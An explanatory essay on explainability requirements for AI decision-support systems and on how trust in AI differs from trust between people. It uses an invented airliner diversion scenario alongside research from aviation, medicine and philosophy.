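# Explainability requirements for AI systems that work with people, and how trust in them differs from trust between people

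## What explanation, trust and reliance mean when people work with AI

Explainability requirements set out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system must show the people who work with it about how it arrives at its outputs. They appear in regulations, purchasing contracts and engineering specifications. They matter most where a person and a system share a job and the person is responsible for the result, as when a doctor reads a scan alongside diagnostic software or a pilot uses a computed ranking to choose where to land. The usual argument for them is that explanations make people trust the system. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) found that studies of that link had produced mixed results. They also found that the field lacked precise definitions of explainability and trust, so this section starts by defining the terms.

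The following example is invented and recurs throughout. An airliner with two pilots and 170 passengers is in cruise when one of its hydraulic systems fails. The aircraft can still fly safely, but it will need more runway to stop and cannot continue to its destination. An AI system on a cockpit tablet ranks the airports within reach. It proposes Northfield, 24 minutes ahead, and ranks Eastmere, 15 minutes behind, second. The only text next to Northfield is "longer landing margin", meaning more runway left over after the aircraft stops. Each minute the crew fly on adds two minutes to the total time to reach Eastmere, so after four and a half minutes Eastmere is no longer quicker to reach. The crew must accept or reject the proposal within that time.

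Real prototypes come close to this. *Development of the Explainable Intelligent Alternate Airport Assistant (EIAAA)*, by Niermann, Küls and colleagues, describes a tablet application from the German Aerospace Center that weighs 16 categories of information and recommends three airports. Without it, a crew gathers weather, aircraft status and airline preferences from separate sources. That can take up to 20 minutes, while the aircraft flies about 14 kilometres a minute.

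### Explanation, explainability and transparency

The line "longer landing margin" is an explanation, meaning information that helps a person understand how or why a system produced an output or action. An explanation can also be a mark on a screen. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes sessions in which air traffic controllers watched software agents run a simulated sector while a display marked the aircraft each agent had treated as relevant. One aircraft was marked because a faster one was catching up with it. The mark helped the controllers spot a mistake. They noted that the gap was closing at only 12 knots and concluded that the agent was over-cautious.

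Explainability is a system's capability to give explanations that its users can understand and use in the time they have. In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also distinguishes this capability from the information itself, and includes timing in its definition. A complete account of the ranking that takes ten minutes to read would not make the diversion system explainable to this crew, even if it suited an engineer.

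Transparency is broader than explanation and covers any information about a system beyond its outputs, including explanations, test results, limits and training. Quintero Guzman, Suchan and Djartov (2026), in *Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions*, trained three models to choose alternate airports as pilots would, using scenarios they had built up from a pilot survey. The best model matched the expected choice in 86% of cases. The crew could use that figure to judge the system in general, but not to learn why it put Northfield first on this flight. Another of the models scored 78% and used explicit if–then thresholds, which a person can read as reasons.

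Pilots seem to want explanations of what a system's evaluations include at least as much as reasons for its recommendations. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots through three diversion scenarios in a flight simulator, with different versions of a support system, and interviewed them afterwards. Three pilots wondered why the system had made a certain recommendation. Seventeen wanted to know what its evaluations took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included final reserves or whether the flight time included the approach. A requirement to explain only the reasons for a recommendation would not have covered this more common question.

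An explanation can also be plausible without being faithful. A faithful explanation matches what actually produced the output; a merely plausible one only sounds right. Suppose the invented system gives each airport a score out of ten on four criteria, multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results. (The recommendations in the simulator study came from a weighted sum too, with more criteria.)

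| Criterion | Weight | Northfield | Eastmere | Effect on Northfield's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 0.3 | 6 | 9 | −0.9 |
| Landing margin | 0.2 | 9 | 8 | +0.2 |
| Crosswind | 0.2 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Passenger handling | 0.3 | 9 | 3 | +1.8 |
| Weighted total | 1.0 | 7.7 | 6.6 | +1.1 |

Northfield ranked first because of its passenger-handling score, which covers buses, hotels and onward flights. Its longer landing margin is a sensible reason for pilots with a hydraulic failure to go there, but it didn't decide the ranking. If both airports had a landing-margin score of 8, Northfield would still win by 7.5 to 6.6. If both had a passenger-handling score of 3, Eastmere would win by 6.6 to 5.9. A crew who knew this might well prefer Eastmere, to spend nine minutes less in a damaged aircraft. Anyone can run this check by hand with four criteria, but with dozens of criteria or a neural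 network, it takes deliberate experiments.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude of accepting vulnerability to another party because one expects it to act well in some respect. The definition descends from work on trust between people in organisations, chiefly a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which makes risk essential: where the truster has nothing to lose, trust does not come into it. The captain who expects the ranking to be sound, and would stake the landing on it, trusts the system. Trustworthiness is whether the system in fact deserves that trust, whatever the captain feels about it. The two often part company. As Visser and colleagues point out, even the most trustworthy model will leave some people unconvinced, and people often trust models that do not merit it. (How well theories of trust between people carry over to software is a question for the next section.)

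Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Suppose the captain has seen the diversion system misjudge the weather on two earlier flights and trusts it very little. The hydraulic checklist takes up three of the available minutes, so nobody has time to call up reports airport by airport. The captain accepts Northfield, relying on the system completely despite having little trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. If this captain had filled in a questionnaire about trust before the flight, the answers would have led us to predict the wrong behaviour.

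People can also agree with a system without relying on it. In one scenario of the simulator study, a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the sea, and the system favoured Casablanca. All but one of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca, but so did seven of the eight who had no AI support. Casablanca was the nearest airport, and the pilots would have gone there anyway.

Whether reliance is a good thing depends on whether the output is right. Appropriate reliance means following the system when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Some authors write "overtrust" and "disuse" for these two failures, which blurs the line between attitude and behaviour. Suppose that works have closed half of Northfield's runway and the notice has not reached the system. The possible outcomes are then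 these:

| | The crew follow the proposal | The crew reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Northfield is a sound choice | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Half its runway is closed | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance |

After rejecting a bad proposal, the crew still has to find a better airport. Error recovery means rejecting a wrong output and then reaching the correct answer, which is harder than only rejecting the output.

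A crew that accepted all the advice of a system that was right 19 times in 20 would usually make the right choice. Raees and Papangelis would not count that as appropriate reliance, because the pilots are merely complying and cannot tell when the system is wrong. Measuring that ability takes some care, and later sections discuss how to do it.

Zhang and colleagues observed overreliance in a setting very like the invented one. In their third scenario, a power cut closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing, and the system recommended nearby Hanover. It took no account of traffic, although other flights bound for Hamburg would also head to Hanover and fill it up. The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only what its table showed. Six of the eight pilots who worked with recommendations alone still chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the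 eight who worked without AI. The best estimate is that the risk was six times as high with recommendations alone, but this is very uncertain because the groups were so small. The 95% confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from just under 1 to 39.

The study also shows a problem with the definitions, which assume that an output is either right or wrong. Most diversion decisions have no single right answer, so the researchers looked at the pilots' reasoning. They counted pilots who never considered traffic as overreliant, but not those who considered it and still expected to get into Hanover. Anyone who sets a requirement for appropriate reliance in a field like this will also have to decide what counts as an error.

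### How people and AI share the work

The importance of a person's judgement depends on what the system is allowed to do without it. EASA sorts AI applications into levels by what the system does and how much authority the user keeps, where authority means the ability to decide without the other party's approval. The last column of the table below applies these levels to the invented case.

| Level | Who decides | Who acts | What the user can override | The diversion system at this level |
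|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, human augmentation | The user | The user | Nothing to override; the system only gathers and analyses information | Shows predicted fuel and landing margin for each airport |
| 1B, human assistance | The user, with support | The user | Any proposal, by amending or rejecting it | Proposes Northfield |
| 2A, cooperation | The user, or the system under the user's direction | The system | Every decision and every action | Flies the diversion after the crew approve it |
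| 2B, collaboration | Both; the system takes some decisions alone | Both, reassigning tasks as they go | Every action | Picks Northfield and starts the turn while the captain runs the checklist |
| 3A, safeguarded advanced automation | The system | The system | Selected decisions and actions, when an alert calls for it | Diverts the aircraft while someone on the ground stands by |
| 3B, non-supervised advanced automation | The system | The system | Nothing; no user takes part | Diverts an aircraft that no one is supervising |

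At Levels 1 and 2, the user remains accountable for the operation. A system's level is based on its full capability and stays fixed, so a higher-level system does not drop to 1B when the crew use it only for advice.

The invented system is at level 1B. A single suggestion that the user can only validate or amend still counts as 1B. EASA's example is software that picks a radio frequency out of air traffic control speech and offers it to the pilot. The pilot formally keeps full authority, as did the six who chose Hanover. The levels describe who may decide, but a person who is free to reject a proposal may still not think of the reason to reject it.

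The boundaries between levels are less clear than the table suggests. One passage of the concept paper treats automatic action after the user's decision as a mark of Level 2A, yet the radio example stays at 1B even if the frequency goes into the avionics automatically once the pilot accepts it. Another example is an experimental Boeing system that taxis an aircraft along a route the crew have confirmed. It reads the clearance back to ground control without waiting for the crew's approval, which is a small piece of 2B authority. The system is classified as 2A, the closest match, although the general guidance is to choose the highest level a system meets, and the higher one in case of doubt. Anyone classifying a system should expect disagreement, and would do well to record who decides, acts and overrides for each task rather than rely on the label.

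EASA also had to invent an example for Level 2B, a virtual co-pilot called Proxima for large aircraft with a single human pilot. In 2024 it knew of no compelling Level 2 application outside research. In a conference paper, EASA (2026) has since listed an additional Level 0, for automation that gathers and analyses information with no direct user and no link to a decision. In June, EASA (2026) released a draft third issue of the concept paper that extends to Level 3, where the user may be remote or absent. Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

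### Who wants an explanation

EASA names four groups with an interest in explanations: a system's developers, its certifiers, the operators who work with it, and the investigators who later examine what it did. Developers, certifiers and investigators want much the same detailed view of the system's inner workings, so they can find errors, establish which inputs drive which outputs and see where performance drops. Operators want to anticipate what the system will do and understand what it has just done.

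One of EASA's worked examples shows how much the explanations that engineers, investigators and pilots need can differ. A landing aid from the company Daedalean finds the runway in a camera image and computes guidance from it. Its engineers use saliency analysis, which picks out the parts of an image that most affected the network's output, to check that the network is not relying on some object beside the runway. Investigators would want the recorded inputs and outputs. A saliency map would be little use to a pilot on final approach, who instead gets a small zoomed-in picture of the runway with the detected corners marked. If the marked corners match the real ones, which the pilot can check at a glance, the guidance is good. This picture would do little to help an engineer work out why the network fails in fog.

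The 170 passengers belong to none of the four groups. They are affected persons, who are subject to the decision but do not work with the system. The pilots are its users. The developer built the system, and the deployer, here the airline, put it to use. All of these parties come up again, but the focus from here on is on the people who operate AI systems, because they have to act on an output while there is still time to reject it.

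## How trust in an AI system differs from trust between people

If the crew with the hydraulic failure had no tablet, they could call their dispatcher, the airline employee on the ground who plans flights and follows them by radio. The dispatcher might answer in the same words the tablet showed, "Northfield, longer landing margin", and the captain would still have four and a half minutes to choose. But the captain knows a good deal about dispatchers, and perhaps about this one, and much of that knowledge has no counterpart for the tablet. Designers often hope that an explanation will make up for the missing knowledge, but whether it can depends on what that knowledge is.

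### What trust in a person rests on

Much of the research on trust at work, and later on trust in machines, starts from the model in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which also underlies the definition of trust used here. In this model, trust depends on how readily a person trusts others in general and on three judgements about the other party. Ability is skill in the matter at hand. Benevolence is wanting to do the truster good, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A captain might think that the dispatcher reads weather charts well, cares whether this crew lands safely, and would not skew the advice to save the airline money.

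Lacking one of these qualities can undermine trust even when the others are present. Mayer and colleagues imagine a mentor who is skilled and honest but has no attachment to a junior employee. The employee would hesitate to admit a mistake, because the mentor might use the admission to help the company at the employee's expense. Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from prediction. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the reaction, but that doesn't make them willing to bring bad news.

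Philosophers distinguish trusting someone from merely relying on them. In 1986, Annette Baier argued that we feel betrayed when trust is broken but only disappointed when reliance fails. Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* illustrates this with a person who walks past your door at five to twelve every day, so that you start to use them as your cue to leave for class. You would have no complaint if they didn't come one day, unless they had promised to knock.

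There is no agreement on what exactly the promise adds. Baier thought that trust counts on the other person's goodwill. Critics replied that we trust strangers without supposing they feel any, and that a confidence trickster counts on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* entry goes through these objections and the rival theories:

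- Russell Hardin held that trustworthy people want the relationship to continue, and so fold the other person's interests into their own. This lets in an employer who treats the women on his staff well only so that he can keep them around to fantasise about. He is reliable, but they would hardly call him trustworthy if they knew.
- Richard Holton located trust in the truster, who treats the other party as a responsible person and is ready to feel betrayed. But people also fail us by accident, when betrayal would be the wrong thing to feel.
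- Karen Jones's later view is that trustworthy people treat the fact that someone is counting on them as a reason to come through. They can only do this if they know about it.
- Katherine Hawley thought it enough that a person has a commitment and will act in line with it, for whatever motive. Her account fits the dispatcher well, whose job carries the commitment whether or not the dispatcher likes the crew.

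People setting requirements don't have to choose between these theories. Each identifies a reason for the captain to expect good advice in an unprecedented situation. A record of past performance is a weaker reason there, which is why *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust "naïve" when it rests only on having seen a technology work.

### Which of these supports an AI system has

In 2004 John Lee and Katrina See adapted the three judgements to automation. *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)* (McGrath, Duenser and colleagues, 2024) describes their adaptation, and the table below applies it to the diversion system.

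| In a person | In an automated system | What the captain might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance: how reliable, accurate and predictable it is and has been | How often have its rankings been sound? |
| Integrity | Process: how well its way of working fits the situation and the user's goals | Do its weights make sense for a damaged aircraft? |
| Benevolence | Purpose: what its designers meant it to do | Did the developer build it to find safe landings or cheap ones? |

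Ability applies to AI systems almost as it does to people, but integrity and benevolence don't really carry over. A dispatcher shows integrity by sticking to a principle when it would be easier not to, and the tablet has no such temptation to resist. A machine also has no good intentions to judge, so Lee and See had to apply benevolence to its designer instead.

The captain can also foresee a person's errors more easily, because their minds are similar. The captain knows that a dispatcher at the end of a night shift may misread a figure or miss a notice, and can ask about those things. This works fairly well even though people have poor insight into their own reasons. The captain has no similar way to foresee that an AI system's ranking will put hotels ahead of landing a damaged aircraft nine minutes sooner.

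People also reveal their doubts by hesitating. In experiments by Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie (2007), people usually found a confident source more believable than one whose confidence varied. *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that this preference reversed when the confident source turned out to be wrong about something it had stated confidently, while the other source was wrong about something it had been unsure of. People then treated the second source's doubts as informative. If the tablet shows "Northfield" in the same type whether the scores are 7.7 to 6.6 or 7.7 to 7.6, the captain sees no sign of doubt when the scores are close.

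An AI system can be more useful to people who can predict its errors. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) discusses a model that is right only half the time but whose errors follow a pattern. Suppose a system that chooses between two airports is right 90% of the time near the coast and 10% of the time in the mountains, and half the flights are in each area. Its overall accuracy is 50%, no better than a coin flip. A crew who know the pattern can follow the system near the coast and choose the other airport in the mountains, and they will be right 90% of the time without any change to the model.

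The tablet has no motives, so it lacks goodwill and any wish to keep the relationship going, but it also has no career to protect and no grudges. The developer does want to keep a relationship going, but with the airline that pays for the system. If Hardin is right about interests, the developer will put the airline's interests first and consider the pilots' only as far as the two coincide. In the invented ranking, somebody chose to weight passenger handling more heavily than landing margin.

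Sanctions also give a captain reason to expect care from a dispatcher, who can lose a job and a good name for reckless advice. Mayer and colleagues would say that sanctions make trust less necessary, since they reduce the truster's exposure. Penalties can't deter the tablet. They can deter its developer, but only indirectly and usually long after the landing. The system's performance record can serve as its reputation, but an update can change its behaviour while its name and icon stay the same. The captain's experience of last year's version may then not apply to the current one.

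The dispatcher is also accountable for the advice. If the captain asks "Have you checked the runway notices?", the dispatcher would have to defend the answer at an inquiry. A conversational AI system could reply too, perhaps faster and in more detail, but its reply is another output that may not reflect how the ranking was produced, and nobody in the conversation is accountable for it.

People also use someone's skill at one task to predict their skill at another. Mayer and colleagues warn that even human ability is specific to a domain, and that a fine analyst may be hopeless with customers. Still, a dispatcher who calculates fuel well can probably read a weather report. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this inference about language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They collected about 19,000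 examples across 79 tasks of how people generalised from a model's answer on one question to its likely success on another. Where mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them. People misjudged what the models were good at, and a stronger model gave them more reason to use it beyond its abilities. Newer models may have different weaknesses, but people will still apply expectations they formed by dealing with other people.

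An AI system's errors can also spread further than a person's. A muddled dispatcher misleads the few flights on that desk, while a fault in a model repeats on every aircraft that carries it, whenever the conditions recur. Shared faults also undermine second opinions. If two dispatchers are each wrong one time in 20, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about one time in 400. If a model has the same error rate, two tablets running it on the same data will both be wrong one time in 20, so the captain learns nothing from their agreement.

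Advice can become wrong because many people follow it. If every flight bound for Hamburg in the simulator scenario had used the same system, its recommendation to divert to Hanover would have helped fill that airport. A pilot checking the advice for a single flight would not have found the problem.

### Whether AI can be trusted at all

Some philosophers conclude that "trust" is the wrong word for AI because so much of what supports trust between people is missing. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues this against a European Commission expert group that wanted people to trust AI technology itself. On Ryan's analysis, all the main accounts of trust require that the truster have confidence in the other party, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. AI can meet those conditions. But accounts based on goodwill also require that the trusted party be moved by being counted on,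 which AI can't be because it has no feelings. Accounts based on obligation require that the trusted party be an appropriate target of blame, and AI isn't one.

The remaining account, which Ryan calls the rational account, treats trust as just a favourable prediction. AI can be trusted in this sense, but so can a lift, and Ryan concludes that the account describes reliance, not trust. One of Ryan's examples, borrowed from Herman Tavani, is a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light on the way to the hospital. Its owner could feel let down, but Tavani concedes that it would be unfair to call this betrayal.

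The argument is valid if one accepts its definition of trust, but people who hold the rational account don't. They would say that we do trust lifts, though not in a very interesting way. AI systems are now far more capable than the narrow ones Ryan wrote about, but this doesn't settle the matter either, because the missing conditions concern feeling and moral responsibility, which skill alone doesn't supply. I think both sides can share Ryan's practical worry that talk of trustworthy AI may let developers shift blame onto their product. One can refuse to let them do that whether or not one uses the word "trust".

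Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp give an account of trustworthiness that does not require goodwill. As *Beyond the algorithm* describes it, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions and others from a history of successful performance. The account therefore makes room for normative expectations of a machine, but it needs to settle whose purposes count. If the developer of the diversion system meant its ranking to keep hotel costs down, and it has always done so, the system meets its obligations perfectly while serving the crew badly.

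Jacovi and Miller require the terms of trust to be explicit. On their definition, a person trusts an AI system to keep a particular contract, such as "rank airports by safety first", if the person believes the system can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to the system's actions. The trust is warranted if the system's actual capability causes it. To test this, they propose measuring people's trust, secretly making the system worse or better, and measuring again. If a captain trusts the tablet because of its polished map, the trust won't change when the rankings get worse, which shows that it was unwarranted.

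This proposal is the most useful one for anyone writing a requirement, because it forces them to say what the system is supposed to do. But a tablet cannot make a promise, and Jacovi and Miller say that the word "contract" implies an obligation on the developer. Part of what looks like trust in the system is therefore a claim against a company.

Nguyen argues that we can trust things that aren't agents. Climbers talk of trusting a rope, and people who have lived through an earthquake say they no longer trust the ground. On Nguyen's view, trusting something in this sense means relying on it without questioning whether it will hold. Nobody has time to check everything, so we trust ropes, the ground and our own memory in this way. When something we trust like this fails, the shock is more than disappointment, because we had made it part of how we think and act. Nguyen presents this as one of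 several forms of trust, and doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral criticism.

The view that trusting something means no longer questioning it seems to describe people at work accurately. The six pilots who chose Hanover without considering traffic seem to have stopped questioning the tablet. The view also explains why such trust is both valuable and dangerous, since skipping checks saves a crew time but those checks would catch an error. It doesn't explain how to decide what to trust in this way. A crew might sensibly stop questioning the tablet's distance figures, which are easy to verify in advance, and keep questioning its ranking.

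Another reply is that trust in AI is really trust in people. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* treats "trusting AI" as a metaphor for trusting those who design or use it, because trust needs someone accountable. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, argue for a dual view, in which users rely on the technology and trust its supplier. But a climber deciding whether to use Nguyen's old rope cares whether it will hold after years of use, not about the manufacturer's goodwill. Machine learning widens this gap between trusting the maker and relying on the product, since developers often cannot say in detail why their own models behave as they do. A captain may fully trust the developer's honesty and still not know whether Northfield is the right choice tonight. Conversely, Duenser and Douglas note that someone can distrust a company's values and still use its product, because they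 accept the regulations it complies with.

*Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023) points out that if we reserve the word "trust" for people, it becomes harder to say that we distrust machines. Pilots need to be able to say this, and the definition of trust used here allows them to, without implying that the tablet cares about anyone or can take the blame.

### What experiments have found

People respond differently to the same advice depending on whether it comes from a person or a machine, but they don't always favour the person. In *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree, and Reliability on Operator Interaction With Decision Support Systems*, Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) showed participants written descriptions of human and automated advisers, presented as novices or experts. Participants expected the automation to be more reliable at both levels of expertise. They trusted the automated novice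 more than the human novice, but the human expert more than the automated expert.

In a second study, participants screened luggage with advice that was right either 90% or 70% of the time. This time they reported more trust in automation throughout. But when the advice was right 70% of the time, errors by the "expert" automation made them less willing to take its advice than the human expert's. Their reported trust therefore didn't match their use of the advice, as with the captain who accepted Northfield while trusting the tablet very little.

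In a later experiment, *Who's the real expert here?*, participants had advice from both a human and an automated adviser as they chose a route for a military convoy through an area with roadside bombs and insurgents. They leaned towards the human adviser, and the bias reversed only when the two advisers were described as differing far more in expertise.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied how people respond to seeing a forecaster make mistakes. In the five studies of *Algorithm Aversion*, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it outperform the person. They lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

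People may lose more trust in a machine than they should after seeing it make an error, but errors they can't see don't reduce their trust. The pilots who followed the system to Hanover had not seen it fail, so their behavior is consistent with this. Both problems may well arise with a cockpit support system, with crews ignoring good advice after one conspicuous blunder and following bad advice when they can't see the flaw.

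Trust also changes with experience, and the direction seems to depend on what the system looks like. In *Human Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of the research, Glikson and Woolley (2020) found that trust in robots tended to start low and grow with use, much as it does between people. Trust in software tended to start high and fall, whether the software had a virtual character or worked unseen inside another product. If so, an airline that surveys its pilots in their first month with new software will find more trust than they will have later.

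Human-like cues can slow the loss of trust when an AI system's advice gets worse. *Almost Human* (de Visser et al., 2016) reports three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a person gave participants advice that grew steadily less reliable. Trust fell less the more human the adviser seemed, especially under uncertainty. When the advisers also tried to repair trust in a human way, the differences between them largely disappeared. This slower loss of trust is called "trust resilience", which sounds like a benefit, but it put participants in more danger of overreliance because the advice was getting worse.

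Other results on human-like cues are less consistent. *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies* (Choung, David and Ross, 2022) cites studies that found weak effects or none. McGrath and colleagues compare two meta-analyses. The one on robots found that trust depended mainly on the robot and little on the user or the setting. The one on AI found that the system, the user and the setting all mattered, and that human-like features and language were among the predictors of trust.

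Conversational systems give these cues because they talk. Choung and colleagues surveyed students about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, and then a representative sample of Americans about smart technologies in general. In the second survey, trust had two dimensions: human-like qualities, such as values, and functionality. Greater trust on either dimension was associated with a stronger intention to use the technology, and functionality had the larger total effect. However, people who intend to use a technology may not rely on it appropriately.

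Newer comparisons suggest that people tend to prefer AI-written medical advice to doctors' advice, but trust advice less when they believe AI was involved. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people identical medical advice and varied its supposed source. People rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic if they believed AI had been involved, and were less willing to follow it. Shekar and colleagues (2025), in *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, had 300 people evaluate answers by doctors and by a language model. Participants could not reliably tell them apart and tended to prefer the model's. They rated even the model's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors'.

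People therefore still prefer a human expert when they judge advice by its labelled source, but fluent writing can outweigh that preference when they judge the answer itself. Neither study had people work with an adviser and see it make mistakes, so the studies don't show whether people still judge a machine's errors more harshly than a person's. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024), in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, expect human-like, personalised assistants to make inappropriate influence and dependence more likely. The findings on fluent but inaccurate answers are consistent with that.

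### What an explanation can replace

Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in connection with principles of AI ethics. Of these, 108 discussed trust in the context of transparency and explainability, and many assumed that these build trust. Where the papers had evidence, it was unclear when explanations help, or whom. Explanations can expose faults that users would otherwise have missed, which Peters and Visser (2023) discuss in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* as one possible reason for the mixed results. In that case the explanation has succeeded by lowering trust, but it would not meet a requirement that explanations raise trust.

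Among the things that support trust between people, explanations can best replace having a similar mind. A captain who cannot guess how the tablet goes wrong can be told that its ranking does not include runway notices from the last hour. This restores some of the captain's ability to foresee errors and limits unsafe inferences from one task to another. But the explanation has to come while the captain is deciding. A briefing beforehand was not enough for the pilots who chose Hanover.

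An explanation can also let the user check the system's reasoning against their own knowledge. Jacovi and Miller say that for this, the user must understand how the system really reached its output and have prior views about what good reasoning on that question looks like. A captain has such views about landing a damaged aircraft, but a passenger shown the system's table of weights might follow every line and be no better able to judge the system's reasoning. The user doesn't have to follow everything, though. A patient who can't read medical studies can still take some assurance from a doctor who cites respectable ones.

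An explanation can disclose the motives behind a ranking, but it can't give the system motives it lacks. If the crew can see that passenger handling decided the tablet's ranking, they know whose priorities they are about to act on, but the explanation doesn't make the tablet care about the crew.

Repairing trust needs similar care. A dispatcher's apology may express regret and an intention to do better, which the dispatcher can act on. An apology on a screen changes nothing if the same model is still running. It would be more useful to tell the next crew, "The runway notice arrived late, and the fault is not yet fixed." For users who trust too much, Peters and Visser describe methods that de Visser and colleagues proposed for reducing trust, such as showing examples of failures, the system's performance history or its limitations. These methods draw on transparency in the wider sense, and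 most of them can reach the crew before the flight.

If the tablet's line about landing margin is misleading, someone at the developer or the airline has to answer for it, because the tablet can't be held accountable. Making the explanation longer or friendlier would not change that. An explanation also can't restore the independence of a second opinion. Eight crews might each read a sound reason for going to Hanover without learning that the other seven were going there too. Only someone who can see all eight flights can catch that error.

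## Deciding whether the system must explain itself

The developer has to build and check explanations, and the crew have to read them during the flight. If only a less accurate system can give explanations, its extra errors may hurt someone. Anyone writing requirements therefore has to decide first whether to ask for explanations at all. Several philosophers think that accuracy is usually enough.

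### The argument that accuracy is enough

The argument comes mainly from medicine. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, opposes it but sets out its main versions. One is by Alex John London, who pointed out in 2019 that doctors often can't say why their treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing its mechanism, and it is still uncertain how lithium stabilises mood. Doctors were justified in using these drugs because there was evidence that they worked. Convincing theories have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. London called a blanket preference for simpler models over more accurate ones a "lethal prejudice".

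London asked for more than accuracy. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks it had been tested on, and he wanted trials comparing it with standard care before doctors used it. His example of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia shows why. Rich Caruana and colleagues found that the network rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk of dying than average. In the data they were, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the score to decide who needed intensive care would have put them in danger. Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model whose weights they could read and correct. London replied that the prediction was right for patients who get standard care, and that the mistake would be using it to answer a different question. That seems correct, but somebody still has to notice that the question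 is different, and a readable model makes this easier.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, defend a view called computational reliabilism. They imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. On their view, medical staff are justified in believing its results if it is a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They look for four kinds of evidence of this:

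- checks of the system against known solutions and experimental data
- tests of whether a result comes from the subject matter or from some quirk of the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the judgement of experts

None of these requires anyone to follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma argue that reliability justifies belief but is "necessary but not sufficient" for action, though people sometimes cite this paper as if reliability were enough to justify using a system. Suppose an algorithm correctly detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups put safety first, and the algorithm's reliability doesn't settle which of them is right. According to Durán and Jongsma, doctors must be able to explain to a patient what the suggested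 treatment would mean, but don't have to explain the algorithm.

They also doubt that explanations would solve the problem. The tool that explains an opaque system is usually another algorithm, so a doctor who trusts its heat map has to trust two opaque systems. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that if the explaining model matched the original completely, the original would not have been a black box. If it doesn't match, its explanations are either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They would rather have experts test and certify how well the system performs.

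An explanation can be incomplete and still useful, so the dilemma is less damaging than it looks. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. People can also test an explanation against the system's behaviour without trusting a second algorithm. One such test is to change a single score and see whether Northfield still wins, as in the earlier check on "longer landing margin".

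In a 2020 version of the argument, Maya Krishnan considers three reasons for wanting explanations and argues that each can be met without them. As Buijsman describes it, the first reason is that decision-makers need justified beliefs, and Krishnan answers, like Durán and Jongsma, that a reliable process supplies them. The second is that explanations expose discrimination, but people can find it by comparing outcomes across groups. The third is that a person has to reconcile their own judgement with the system's, and Krishnan thinks they only need to know which features the system considered.

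The six pilots who followed the system to Hanover give some reason to doubt the last answer. They knew, at least in principle, which factors the system considered, but knowing this didn't prompt them to think about the traffic it left out.

All of this assumes that making a system explainable makes it less accurate. Buijsman cites several studies that found no clear trade-off, so it is worth measuring the difference on the task in question before giving up either accuracy or explanations. In the study of models that choose alternate airports, the model with readable thresholds matched the expected choice eight percentage points less often than the best model. Whether that difference is acceptable depends on which airports it got wrong and whether pilots could catch the errors.

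### Whether people meet the same standard

People are not very good at explaining their decisions either. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that we may have little or no direct access to our own higher-order thinking. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare describe one of their studies, in which passers-by judged articles of clothing laid out in a row and chose the right-most far more often than the others. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned its position. They gave other reasons, and nearly all denied that position could have affected them.

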